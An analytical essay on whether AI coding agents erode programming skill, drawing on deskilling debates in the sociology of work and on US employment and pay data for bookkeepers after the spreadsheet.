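If writing code has become like arithmetic, testing programmers without AI looks pointless. Beckett says that asking a senior engineer to write boilerplate by hand is like asking a structural engineer to calculate loads without software. John Wang, a company co-founder, recalls in *How we learned to stop worrying and love the AI* (2025) that his teacher made him memorise square roots because he wouldn't always have a calculator. He thinks banning AI from technical interviews is like banning calculators from maths tests in the 1990s. Canva, a design software company, announced in *Yes, you can use AI in our interviews* that it now expects candidates for several engineering jobs to use AI in technical interviews, since its engineers use it at work.

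The argument that programming skill is changing or no longer needed is strong against some evidence of erosion. Jarett Malouf's failed coding test, for example, mostly measured his ability to write code from memory, which he may never need to do again. If the evidence shows only that programmers forget syntax, it is about as worrying as an accountant being out of practice at long division.

The comparison with a calculator assumes that the tool will be available, which is increasingly safe to assume, and that it will be right. A calculator is right every time, so an accountant needs mental arithmetic only to notice when she has mistyped a number. An AI agent's output varies in quality, so the programmer has to notice when it is wrong. A test without AI is therefore useful if it measures whether the programmer can predict what a formula will do for a customer with no orders, but not if it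 measures typing. Beckett himself agrees with the rule against AI during interviews, because using it live "wouldn't measure anything useful," but he objects that interviewers never asked how he works with it the rest of the time.

In CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers*, Carlos Baquero, a computer scientist at the University of Porto, describes a skill that nobody needs anymore. Trained operators of the comptometer, a mechanical calculator, could enter 233 by pressing three keys at once. Schools trained more than 20,000 operators a year in the 1920s, and the skill has since vanished. But Baquero also says that skills often disappear faster than the systems that need them, and points to the COBOL programs that companies still run. He thinks someone who has learned only to write prompts may be unable to tell that the code doesn't do what she asked.

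### The view that the skill will not be needed

The argument that programming skill is becoming obsolete starts from how well agents now write code, which is hardly in dispute. Paxton wrote in *What Remains of Software Engineering* (November 2026) that agents are "really, really good at writing code now." Gergely Orosz of The Pragmatic Engineer found that AI matches his results in less time in languages he knows, and does better than he does in languages he knows less well. Maguire's three agents produced an order-search program from a one-paragraph request, and it built and ran on the first attempt a few minutes after he sent the request. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect engineers to keep their jobs, think AI has almost completely compressed the work of writing code.

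How fast AI coding tools are improving matters as much as how capable they are now. In 2020, commenting on a Microsoft demonstration in which a model wrote single functions from comments, Loukides thought that building a large program from a written specification was "probably dozens of years out." Less than six years later, the security company StrongDM had made it a working method. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the company's rules, which forbid people to write or review code. People supply specifications and scenarios that describe how the software should behave. Agents write the code, run it against the scenarios and revise it until it passes. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per person per day on tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for use. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) places this at what Dan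 Shapiro calls the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, where nobody looks at the code.

Agents' ability to check code has lagged behind their ability to write it. Laurie Voss, who blogs as Seldo, judged in September 2026 that agents were mediocre at reviewing, testing, finding bugs and running live systems. But *We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026) assumes that this is temporary, because there is "nothing structural" about those tasks that would stop agents learning them. If that is correct, the paradox of supervision goes away, because programmers will lose the skill of checking code at about the time that companies stop needing it, much as scribes stopped copying books by hand after the printing press, a comparison Cherny makes in Munis's report. In Noahpinion's *The Fall of the Nerds*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues more broadly that the long rise in wealth and status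 of technical professionals may be over.

The argument depends on agents becoming better than people at both writing and checking code before the loss of skill does harm. The trend supports the prediction that agents will become better, but the logs of coding-agent sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite are a reason for caution about the timing. In those sessions, which open-source developers chose to share, vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes that people wrote alone, and only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved work. Agents have improved since, so the figures are dated, but they show the problems that arose when people began skipping review.

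The best objection is that some mistakes come from not having worked out what the software should do. Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*, published 40 years ago, called this the essential difficulty of software and separated it from accidental ones, such as clumsy languages. Better tools reduce only the accidental difficulties. If the shop owner has never decided what she wants a new customer to see, no amount of checking by agents will settle it. An agent can propose something sensible, and usually will, but it may not be what she wants.

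This objection is a good argument that human judgement is still needed, but a weak one for programming skill. The shop owner can answer the question without knowing what `//` means. Seldo similarly concludes that agents can't take over finding out what people want, and that the job that remains is product engineering. Cherny predicts that the title "software engineer" will start to give way to "builder," and says that everyone on his team, including the finance person, writes code with Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. They point out that promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL each hoped that ordinary people would soon do their own programming, which never happened because the barrier was skilled judgement, not syntax.

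### Where the two views collide

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that deciding and delivering have resisted AI for reasons other than its capabilities, so better models will change little. Seldo expects agents to take over everything after the decision, including review and testing. They can't both be right about review, and whether erosion is a problem depends on which of them is. If people must keep judging code, losing the ability to judge it is a serious problem, and the shift from writing to reviewing doesn't help a programmer who can no longer review. If agents will do the judging, programmers can safely lose that ability. An advocate can't argue both that programmers can stop writing code because they will review it and that they can stop reviewing because agents will do that too, since the second claim removes the reason given for the first.

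The evidence that each side cites often fits the other side's argument too. Eight times as much code but only 30% more releases may mean that human judgement is indispensable. It may equally mean that companies slow their agents down by insisting that people read everything, in which case StrongDM's rules would remove the bottleneck. Comparing the defects and releases of teams that stopped reviewing code with those of teams that didn't would show which explanation is right. McCarthy's account of one enthusiastic company is not enough to settle it.

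If skill has moved, good engineers should keep or extend their lead over poor ones using the same agents as the tools improve, whereas the lead should shrink if skill is becoming obsolete. Paxton writes that the gap between good and poor software engineers has never seemed bigger, even as AI gets better. This is one observer's impression, but it dates from late November 2026 and so reflects current tools. For now, it favours the view that skill has moved.

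Agents could also become better than most programmers at checking code but remain worse than the best. Companies would then need fewer reviewers, but those reviewers would need more skill than the average programmer has today. The obsolescence view would be right about most programmers, and the relocation view would be right about the few who remained, who would still need a way to learn to read code.

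## How to tell erosion from a change in what skill consists of

Sociologists had a similar argument about factory and office work in the 1970s and 1980s, and never settled it. One side thought that managers and machines were reducing the skill jobs required, and the other thought that jobs required more knowledge than ever. Fraser argues in *Deskilling* that the two sides meant different things by skill, so their evidence seldom addressed the same question, and the debate faded around 1990. People arguing about coding agents can easily make the same mistake.

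### What scholars have meant by skill

The debate began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman had worked as a coppersmith before he went into publishing, and he used "skill" to mean mastery of a craft, which included both knowledge of a trade's materials and processes and the manual ability to do the work. A craftsman decided how to do a job and then did it. Braverman argued that employers gain control over work, and pay less for it, by splitting the deciding from the doing, which he called the separation of conception from execution.

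His central example is Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management." A machinist in the 1880s started from a drawing and chose for himself how to cut the metal. Taylor worked with twelve variables for the lathe alone, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. He spent 26 years testing combinations of them, cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel, and put the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each step. His machinists may have handled the lathe as deftly as before, but they now had to follow managers' instructions based on his tests instead of their own judgement.

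Braverman believed that the same had happened to programming. In the small data-processing rooms of the 1940s and early 1950s, one person ran all the machines and programmed them by wiring their panels. Computers brought a division of labour in which systems analysts worked out what a program should do and most programmers became coders, who translated the analysts' instructions. Coding took a few months to learn. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) criticised the thesis for its theory, evidence and methods, and others have complained that Braverman neglected the new skills that technology creates. The thesis still has followers. *Introduction* (2026), which opens a journal issue on Braverman, credits him with inspiring studies of work from car making to software development.

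Kenneth Spenner looked for a measure that both sides could accept, and in *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983) he proposed measuring two dimensions of a job directly. Substantive complexity is how difficult and varied the tasks are and how far the worker has to combine them, whether they involve people, mental work or manual work. Autonomy-control is how much say the worker has over what she does, how she does it and how fast. Braverman's side had mostly discussed autonomy, and its opponents complexity. In *Skill* (1990), Spenner reported an emerging consensus on the two dimensions, though by then he no longer minded whether people counted autonomy as part of skill, so long as they didn't ignore it.

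In *What is skill?*, Attewell (1990) contrasted the assumptions behind four approaches to skill, which he called positivist, ethnomethodological, Weberian and Marxist. Positivists treat skill as something an observer can measure, and they rank abstract reasoning highest. Ethnomethodologists, who study how people manage everyday life, think that even walking or holding a conversation is extraordinarily complex. Vesely (2018), in the encyclopedia entry *Skill*, explains that for them mastery means being able to do something without thinking about it.

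Weberians ask who gets to call their work skilled. An occupation that restricts entry and uses jargon can raise its pay and prestige regardless of how hard the work is. Green (2011), in *What is Skill?*, gives the example of British printers, who kept the pay and status of skilled workers long after electronic technology could have replaced their linotype machines. Braverman takes the Marxist approach, which focuses mainly on who controls the work.

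### One change, counted as a loss and as a gain

Suppose the programmer at the online shop stops fixing bugs herself and directs five coding agents instead. She used to look after the order pages, but now she is also responsible for the phone app, the payment system and the warehouse software. She also talks to the people who use them.

On Spenner's measure of complexity, her job has probably become more skilled, because it is more varied and she has more to combine, even though each bug demands less of her. Her autonomy depends on her employer. One company might let her choose what to delegate and what to reject, while another using the same agent might give her a queue of its changes and count how many she approves per hour.

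Braverman's definition can support the view that coding agents restore skill or the view that they erode it. They may restore it because one person again takes a job from the customer's complaint to the finished fix, doing the work of both the analyst and the coder, whose roles Braverman saw being separated. They may erode it because the agent now guesses the cause and chooses the remedy, so the programmer has handed over much of the conception along with the execution. The second reading is closer to Braverman, since he defined mastery by what the worker knows about the process, not by how much of it she oversees.

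An ethnomethodologist would worry about the programmer losing skills that were never in her job description. She may have tried accounts with 39 and 41 orders without thinking about it, so neither she nor her employer would have listed this as a skill or would notice its loss. A Weberian would look at her pay, which may fall if the shop's owner can get a bug fixed without hiring a programmer, even though she can do everything she could before.

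Job data show a mixed change of this kind. In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) used 2011 to 2025 data from O*NET, a US database of what occupations require, and found that AI is making the capabilities that jobs require more specialised and less diverse. This could count as a gain in skill if skill is measured by depth, or a loss if it is measured by breadth. Because the data describe jobs, they don't show whether any worker has lost an ability.

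Green defines skill as a personal quality that produces value, that training can improve, and that society shapes. Under this definition, a change in the work can make an ability stop producing value, and so stop being a skill, even if the person who has it stays the same.

### Five tests

The first question is whether the remaining work still draws on the skill. If it doesn't, losing the skill matters little. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks most losses of skill are like this. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, he points out that telegraph operators' fluency in dots and dashes disappeared when the telegraph lines did. He contrasts this with "erosive de-skilling," in which people lose basic capacities and gain nothing in return.

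But work can depend on a skill that nobody visibly exercises. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may come to delegate tasks whose results they can't accurately judge, and notes that routine work gives people the situational awareness they need for unusual cases. An assessment of erosion therefore has to cover how programmers handle unusual cases as well as routine ones.

It also matters whether *the tool is sometimes wrong or absent, and whether an unskilled user would notice*. Absence is usually the easier problem, because everyone notices when a tool is missing. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching basic celestial navigation because it feared that an enemy might jam GPS. Most sailors will never need a sextant, and Appiah thinks it may be enough for a few of them to know how to use one.

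A software company could likewise keep three people who can debug without an agent and call them in during an outage. That arrangement fails when the tool's output is wrong but looks right, because nobody will call them in unless the person looking at the output has enough skill to notice the error.

People who think skill has changed rather than eroded need to show that the same people have developed a comparably demanding skill. Appiah retells two cases with different outcomes. In the 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff visited pulp mills in the American South, where operators who had judged pulp by touch now watched numbers on a screen. Some used the time to anticipate problems, and one told her that "just thinking has become part of my job." The sociologist Richard Sennett visited a Boston bakery where workers had once judged bread by eye and nose. By the 1990s their successors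 tapped icons on a screen and knew they weren't really bakers.

Training time is a rough guide to whether the new skill is comparable to the old one. Braverman used it to compare traditional apprenticeships of four to seven years with jobs that people learned in weeks. If a newcomer can learn to direct agents in two weeks, that ability hardly replaces debugging skill that takes years to build.

Practicing the new skill is also unlikely to maintain the old one. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report that cognitive training generally improves only the task people train on. Reassuringly, they also conclude from this research that handing a skill to AI may damage that skill without damaging basic abilities such as working memory.

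For atrophy, it matters how quickly people can relearn the old skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, calls this kind of loss the most straightforward to repair, at least in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. That doesn't establish how long relearning takes. Cash and colleagues list as open questions whether refresher training can maintain skills, how often people would need it, and whether people who were more skilled to begin with lose less.

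Whether people can relearn a skill fast enough also depends on how much warning they get. A programmer who needs a month to recover has time if the company's AI supplier announces that its prices will double next quarter, but not if the company's payment system fails on a Saturday night.

The last test is whether newcomers still acquire the skill. *AI as Teammate* calls atrophy the most visible of the failures it describes, because people's scores fall. If juniors never learn the skill, a profession could lose it within one working lifetime without anyone's score falling.

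Fraser adds skill-intensity to Spenner's scheme, meaning how far a job uses, stretches and develops the skills of the person doing it. A junior programmer who approves AI agents' fixes all day could have a job that is high in complexity but low in skill-intensity. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes software that tracks each junior's abilities and assigns tasks just beyond them, with an AI agent supplying templates at first and gradually withdrawing them.

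If the work no longer needs a skill, the other tests hardly matter for erosion, though their answers may matter a great deal to a person who has lost a livelihood. If the work does need the skill and the tool can fail unnoticed, gaining a different skill doesn't make up for the loss. For example, an engineer who has become excellent at writing specifications can still approve a fix that breaks the shop. Whether the loss is temporary then depends on relearning and the training of newcomers.

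### Column addition, remembered syntax and debugging

| Question | Adding columns | Remembering syntax | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the remaining work draw on it? | Barely | Recognising it, yes; recalling it, rarely | Yes, while people judge fixes |
| Can the tool fail without an unskilled user noticing? | Almost never in the adding itself | Seldom | Yes |
| Has a comparable skill formed in the same people? | In some accountants | Little to replace | Disputed |
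| How quickly can people relearn it? | Days, at a guess | Days or weeks, at a guess | Unknown |
| Do newcomers still acquire it? | Yes, at school | Many may only learn to read it | In doubt |

Addition is an easy case of a change in what skill consists of. A spreadsheet correctly adds whatever column it is given, and if someone leaves out the last row, an accountant who knows roughly what the total should be can catch the mistake without adding forty figures in her head. It is less clear whether the people who lost the old skill gained the new ones. Appiah says that accountants moved on to tax strategy and risk analysis, but Harford's totals of clerks lost and accountants gained don't show that any clerk became an accountant. The answer matters for the clerks' livelihoods, but either way the loss of addition isn't erosion.

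Syntax is safe to forget because the computer checks most of it. If a programmer leaves out a bracket, the program usually won't run, and even someone who has forgotten the rule can see that something is wrong. But some mistakes still run. In Python, the language of the shop's page-count formula, `(total + 19) // 20` gives 3 pages for 45 orders, while the same formula with one slash gives 3.2. A programmer who can't remember which symbol drops the remainder can look it up in seconds, but only if she knows that Python has two kinds of division. So she can safely lose recall as long as she can still recognise what she is looking at, which is more or less what Karpathy says has happened to him.

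Debugging is harder to classify. To catch the "page 1 of 0" problem in an agent's fix, the programmer has to ask what happens when there are no orders, the same habit that led her to try 39 and 41. So judging a fix uses debugging skill even when the agent has done all the tracing.

The answer could change as the tools improve. If a second agent checks for empty accounts more reliably than she does, the work no longer requires this part of her skill, as Seldo expects. People would then have to ask the question again for each new generation of agents and each part of debugging, because an agent might be excellent at boundary cases but poor at faults that involve three systems.

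Directing agents may well be a demanding skill in its own right. Paxton's impression that the gap between good and poor engineers is wider than ever suggests that something about the new work is hard. But the good engineers may be ahead because they can debug, in which case directing agents depends partly on debugging skill and will get worse as that skill fades. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results are a reason to doubt that people who learn with AI acquire that skill to the same degree as people who learn without it.

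Of the three, only debugging could count as erosion, and a company still has to decide whether the loss is big enough to act on.

### What lost checking skill costs

A rough sum helps with that decision. The yearly cost of having lost some skill at checking is:

tasks × error rate × drop in the share of errors caught × loss per missed error

In this invented example, a team reviews 1,000 agent-written changes a year, and 2% of them, or 20, contain a serious mistake. Reviewers who are in good practice catch 70% of these mistakes, or 14, while reviewers who have stopped writing and debugging code catch 40%, or 8. The six additional missed mistakes cost $5,000 each, or $30,000 a year. Spending $10,000 worth of working time a year on fixing bugs by hand would be worthwhile if it kept the reviewers in practice, and it would pay for itself even if it prevented only a little more than a third of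 that loss.

If the agents improve until only 0.1% of changes contain a serious mistake, there will be one such mistake a year. The rusty reviewers will miss an extra 0.3 of a mistake on average, which costs $1,500, so spending $10,000 on practice would waste money. With the other figures unchanged, practice breaks even at an error rate of about 0.67%, or one bad change in 150.

The error rate that matters is the one left after automatic tests and review by agents. People who think programming skill is becoming obsolete are in effect predicting that this rate will fall below the break-even point and stay there, while people who think skill has moved to judging code are predicting that it won't. Neither side usually puts it this way, but it would help if they did, because a company could look up its own rate.

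The number of tasks matters just as much, and agents increase it. If the team made eight times as many changes, matching the rise in lines of code in the study Narayanan and Kapoor cite, and the error rate fell to 0.1%, the yearly cost would be $12,000 and practice would again be worth paying for, but only barely. So human checking can still be worthwhile as agents improve, if companies use them to produce far more code.

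An average loss of $5,000 can also come from rare disasters. If 99 missed mistakes in 100 cost nothing and the hundredth costs $500,000, the average is still $5,000. At the 2% error rate, six extra missed mistakes a year would then produce one extra disaster about every 17 years. Such a team would probably go a decade without seeing any harm from lost skill, and its manager could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the practice sessions were a waste. A year or two without trouble is therefore weak evidence that skill hasn't eroded.

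The sum helps a team decide whether to give up a little of the saving from agents to keep its reviewers' skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly suggests accepting minor inefficiencies by giving people some tasks that an agent would otherwise have done. The sum doesn't show whether the team should use agents at all. If they save it $200,000 of work a year, it should keep using them even if its reviewers have become worse and it does nothing about that.

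The drop in errors caught is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. Companies can count changes and estimate error rates and losses from records of past failures, though those records leave out mistakes that nobody has found yet. To measure the drop, a company could plant known mistakes in code and compare how many are caught by reviewers who still debug by hand and by similar reviewers who don't.

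## What computerization did to bookkeepers' jobs and pay

People who compare coding agents to spreadsheets claim that computers took over the dull part of bookkeeping and left people with better work. Employment and pay records can test part of this claim, but they can't show which skills people lost, since a clerk who can no longer add a column in her head may still earn more than before.

### A day to change one number

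Before 1979 a spreadsheet was a sheet of paper, or several taped together, according to *Episode 606* (2017), the radio station WUSF's page for an episode of NPR's *Planet Money*. Harford repeats *Planet Money*'s count of clerk jobs lost and accountant jobs added.

Suppose a bookkeeper has drawn up a firm's cash plan for next year on paper, with the months across the top and the types of income and expense down the side. If the landlord raises the rent from March, she has to rewrite ten rent figures, ten monthly expense totals, and the year's totals for rent and expenses. She must also rewrite ten closing balances, because each month starts with the cash left over from the month before. She could get any of these 32 numbers wrong, so she adds down the columns and across the rows and checks that both give the same grand total. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, told Goldstein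 in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* that one such change could take a day.

With VisiCalc, which cost $99, a bookkeeper typed the formula for a closing balance once (opening cash plus income minus expenses) and copied it along the row. If the rent changed, the bookkeeper only had to enter the new figure, and the program recalculated the balances. According to Boyd, Bricklin recalled that the launch drew twenty friends and relatives and two "real" attendees, but an analyst at Morgan Stanley saw that the program might increase sales of personal computers.

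Sneider became VisiCalc's first registered owner, and his clients soon began asking him what would happen if they hired more people, cut a price or borrowed money. Few had asked such questions before, because each answer had taken a day of erasing. Goldstein adds that spreadsheets spread well beyond accountancy. Doctors used them for anaesthesia, and a casino used one to decide where to put its slot machines. Some of the extra demand for arithmetic was therefore met by people who did it themselves and never hired an accountant.

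The spreadsheet also came late in the computerization of bookkeeping. According to Klaas (2025), the accounting firm Arthur Andersen hired Joseph Glickauf in 1946 to investigate electronic computers, and he built a small counting machine to win over sceptical colleagues. Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, lists the technologies that came between then and now, including punch cards, mainframes, databases and cloud software. Many clerks already worked alongside machines in 1980, so a comparison that starts that year doesn't start from purely manual bookkeeping.

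### Checking the 400,000 and the 600,000

The first of Planet Money's two numbers, the 400,000 clerks lost since 1980, is well supported. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson, uses census data to estimate that the United States had 1.62 million bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks in 1980 and 1.11 million in 2018, a fall of 510,000. Planet Money's episode first ran in 2015, and the number of full-time clerks fell by another 90,000 between then and 2018, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, an official series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's website.

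The timing of the job losses fits the spreadsheet explanation less well. In the same series, the number of full-time clerks fell from 1.11 million in 2000 to 679,000 in 2018. That drop of 433,000 is about 85% as large as the entire decline since 1980 in the census data. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because FRED leaves out part-time and self-employed workers, but most of the loss seems to have come more than twenty years after VisiCalc went on sale. Spreadsheets may have held down the number of clerks in the 1980s while the economy grew, but software that records and matches transactions without a clerk is a likelier cause of the later losses.

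The number of full-time clerks has also risen lately, from a low of 657,000 in 2019 to 890,000 in 2025. Part of that rise may be survey noise, since the count dropped by 91,000 in 2024 and rose by 112,000 the next year. But the end date greatly affects the measured decline since 2000, which is 41% through 2019 and 20% through 2025.

Planet Money's figure of 600,000 new accountants is harder to check because that requires a comparable count for 1980. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* gives only recent figures. It lists 1.801 million accountants and auditors in the labour force, 35,000 of them unemployed, which leaves about 1.77 million in work. If 600,000 of those jobs are new since 1980, there were about 1.17 million then, and the profession has grown by about half.

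The number of accountants grew only about as fast as the whole US labour force, which rose by 60%, from about 107 million in 1980 to 171 million in 2025. On these rough numbers, about one American worker in a hundred was an accountant both before the spreadsheet and now. That is a good result for a profession that lost its arithmetic to machines, but a more modest one than the usual account suggests.

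The number of accountants has not kept rising, contrary to what Evans wrote in May 2026. Fortune (2022) reported that the number of employed accountants and auditors fell 17% between a 2019 peak and 2021. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* puts the loss at 340,000 over five years, leaving 1.6 million, down from an implied 1.94 million. By 2025, the number had recovered about half of that loss.

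Software may have contributed to the shortage of accountants, which would be surprising if it had only made them more valuable. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter treat accounting software as replacing labour in simple tasks and aiding it in complex ones. They found that accounting majors fell from 22% of undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10% to 16%. Accounting majors already earned about $5,000 less than finance majors, and the gap widened over the last decade of that period. Some of the "what if" work that spreadsheets made easy went to finance, and students appear to have followed it.

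These totals can't show whether any of the former clerks became accountants. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for general readers, Autor and Thompson give a reason to doubt that many did: new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those whose expertise has lost its value.

AI may affect accountants differently than spreadsheets did. A study described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, the University of North Carolina's business school, found that companies hiring people with AI skills reduced their demand for traditional accounting work in tax, audit and financial reporting. Firms that used more AI filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical firm's audit costs fell by roughly $425,000. So far, lower accounting costs at these firms have come with less demand for accountants, whereas Sneider's clients asked him more questions once arithmetic took less work.

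### Two clerks, opposite fortunes

Bookkeepers' pay supports the optimistic case better than their job numbers do. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, who in 1980 also spent much of their time on routine work that computers could do.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
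| Inventory clerks, jobs | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and averaged in a way that gives less weight to a few very high earners. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less in 2018.

Autor and Thompson explain why accounting clerks and inventory clerks fared differently by looking at which tasks computers took over. Lower demand for workers would not by itself explain the difference, because jobs and pay would tend to fall together and occupations with similar exposure to automation would fare alike. Autor and Thompson treat each occupation as a bundle of expert tasks, which need the most specialized knowledge, and inexpert tasks, which most workers can do. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks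 with the harder reconciliations and problems. Inventory clerks were left with counting and shelving after stock systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, the hardest parts of their job.

In their mathematical model, each worker has a level of expertise, e, from 0 to 1, and each task has a difficulty, t, on the same scale. Workers are spread evenly along the scale, and a worker can do a task only if e is at least t. Every job also includes generic tasks that anybody can do and no machine can. The important assumption is that a worker must do *all* the tasks in her job that the machine doesn't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can hold the job.

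If a job's hardest task ranks at 0.6, 40% of workers qualify for it. Machines can do every task ranked up to some level, I, which rises over time. When I reaches 0.4, the hardest tasks still need a person, so still only 40% of workers qualify. Each of them gets more done because machines do the easier tasks, and pay goes up. With the paper's illustrative values, machines do a third of the job at that point.

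When I reaches 0.6, machines do half of the job, including the last task that required expertise, so everyone qualifies for it. Employment jumps as newcomers enter, and pay immediately drops to the level of jobs that anyone can do. A fairly small increase in automation, from a third of the job to half, therefore turns a steady rise in pay into a sudden fall.

Thompson's example of that loss, in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, is taxi driving. Since satellite navigation arrived, there are many more drivers, and they earn less. The effect can also reverse within one occupation. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon's stock systems first removed the thinking from warehouse work, and that its robots may now remove the lifting and leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

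The model explains the rise in bookkeepers' pay better than the fall in their numbers. In its equations, the number of people in a job stays constant while machines take over the easier tasks, and falls only relative to occupations that have just lost their last expert task. This is because a clerk who could already reconcile accounts is still qualified when a machine does the adding. The pool of qualified clerks could shrink only if some clerks had done just the easy tasks, and the model rules this out by assuming that every worker does every task. Real accounts departments presumably had many such clerks, so a shrinking pool may well explain the fall in employment, but that explanation doesn't follow from the equations.

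### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test their idea beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to score how much expertise a task requires, without asking anyone's opinion. Specialists coin words for things they discuss often and outsiders seldom do, so a task whose description needs such a word probably requires specialist knowledge.

A word is useful for measuring expertise if it is rare and appears in predictable contexts. "Elasticity" qualifies because readers can guess from it that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is rare too, but it appears in law, medicine, journalism and fiction, so it doesn't indicate any particular expertise. The researchers took their scores from a guide to about 140,000 words in school and college reading. On its logarithmic scale, "color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a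 thousand times rarer. They flipped the scale so that higher means more expert, averaged the scores of the words in each task, and then averaged the tasks in each of 303 occupations. They also adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that most fourth-graders know, because some words, such as "mop", are rare in books but require no expertise.

The task lists come from government job descriptions written in 1977 and 2018. Since the two sets describe the same work in different words, the researchers used a language model to compare the tasks by meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was close to it in meaning, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task was. For file clerks, operating a keypunch machine was removed and entering data into computer systems was added.

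The measure tracks pay. In 1980, occupations one standard deviation more expert (a standard deviation is the typical spread between occupations) paid about 16% more, and by 2018 the gap had roughly doubled. Autor and Thompson say in their essay that this holds after allowing for education and type of occupation. In the paper, those adjustments shrink the gap to about 7% in 1980 and 13% in 2018.

It also ranks some occupations strangely. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much, presumably because dentistry has more unusual words. Executives score low because their job descriptions consist of phrases such as "prepare plans." Such errors matter less in the main tests, which follow the same occupation over time.

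Those tests support the theory. Across the 303 occupations, a one-standard-deviation rise in expertise went with an 18% rise in pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about a 5% fall in employment over a decade, relative to other occupations. Losing expert tasks lowered pay, while losing inexpert ones raised it. Gaining or losing tasks of any kind had a separate effect, which moved pay and employment in the same direction.

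For most occupations, though, this effect is small. Changes in expertise alone account for about 3.5% of the variation between occupations in how pay changed, and about 2% of the variation in employment. A crude measure will understate the true effect, but most of the change in pay over those 38 years still had other causes. Clerical work gained more expertise than any other broad group, about 0.12 of a standard deviation. At the average rate, that predicts a pay rise of roughly 2%. To explain all of the accounting clerks' 39% pay rise, the expertise their tasks required would have had to rise by almost two standard deviations, more than the gap in expertise between a proofreader and an electrician.

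### Other explanations for the clerks' raise

Accounting clerks' 39% rise also looks less exceptional because women's average pay rose by about 40% over the same period. Average pay for all workers rose by only about 25%, but 86.5% of these clerks were women in 2024, according to Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the clerks, because women's average pay rose partly as many women earned degrees and moved into better-paid occupations. Pay rose only about 21% for women with some college education but no four-year degree, and about 16% for clerical workers of both sexes. Accounting clerks' pay clearly rose more than either group's. Something probably did raise the clerks' pay, but by less than 39%.

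Some of the rise in bookkeepers' average pay may have come from lower-paid clerks losing their jobs. If three clerks earn $10 an hour and seven earn $16, the average is $14.20. If the three lose their jobs, the average rises to $16 without anyone getting a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from real raises for the people in the job. They found signs of both but could not estimate precisely how much each contributed.

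Departures alone can't explain the whole rise in pay. If the remaining clerks had earned $18.17 an hour all along, the third who left would have had to average about $6.40, which is implausible when their colleagues earned nearly three times as much. New hires are a more likely explanation. The average clerk in Data USA's profile was 49 in 2024, which means they were about four when VisiCalc went on sale. Employers replaced nearly everyone over 38 years, possibly with better-qualified people. Among clerical workers generally, the share with a college degree rose from about 10% to about 23%.

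The pay figures suggest that the job became more demanding, but they don't show that the people who used to add up the columns learned to do the harder work.

The fall in jobs has a simpler explanation too, which Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote. A firm needs its books balanced only once, so if software lets one clerk record all the invoices that used to take two, the firm may employ just one. The model excludes this by assuming that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers want so much more of its output that spending on it rises. That assumption is reasonable for Sneider's "what if" questions but doubtful for recording invoices, because a shop doesn't issue more invoices when recording them gets cheaper.

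Thompson's advice to managers fits this explanation. He tells MIT Sloan that where automation raises pay and reduces the number of people a role needs, companies can adjust by not replacing people who leave. An employer would do this if it had run out of work for its clerks, but not if it were short of qualified ones.

Falling demand alone would tend to lower pay, so it can't fully explain the change either. The most likely explanation combines the two: firms needed fewer clerks, dropped the least skilled work first, and paid more for people who could do the rest. Data from only two dates can't show how much each part contributed, or which of the many kinds of software between 1980 and 2018 was responsible.

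In a further test, Autor and Thompson predicted each occupation's change in expertise from the routine tasks it had in 1977, expecting computers to take over those tasks. The prediction worked for pay. For employment, the effect was close to zero until they dropped four occupations that automation had almost wiped out, among them telephone operators and office machine operators. It then became about ten times larger and statistically clear. They explain that their model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, and these jobs kept hardly any. But dropping them also excludes the outcome expected by people who think programming will become obsolete. The broader employment result holds with all 303 occupations included. The researchers call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive," which is fair.

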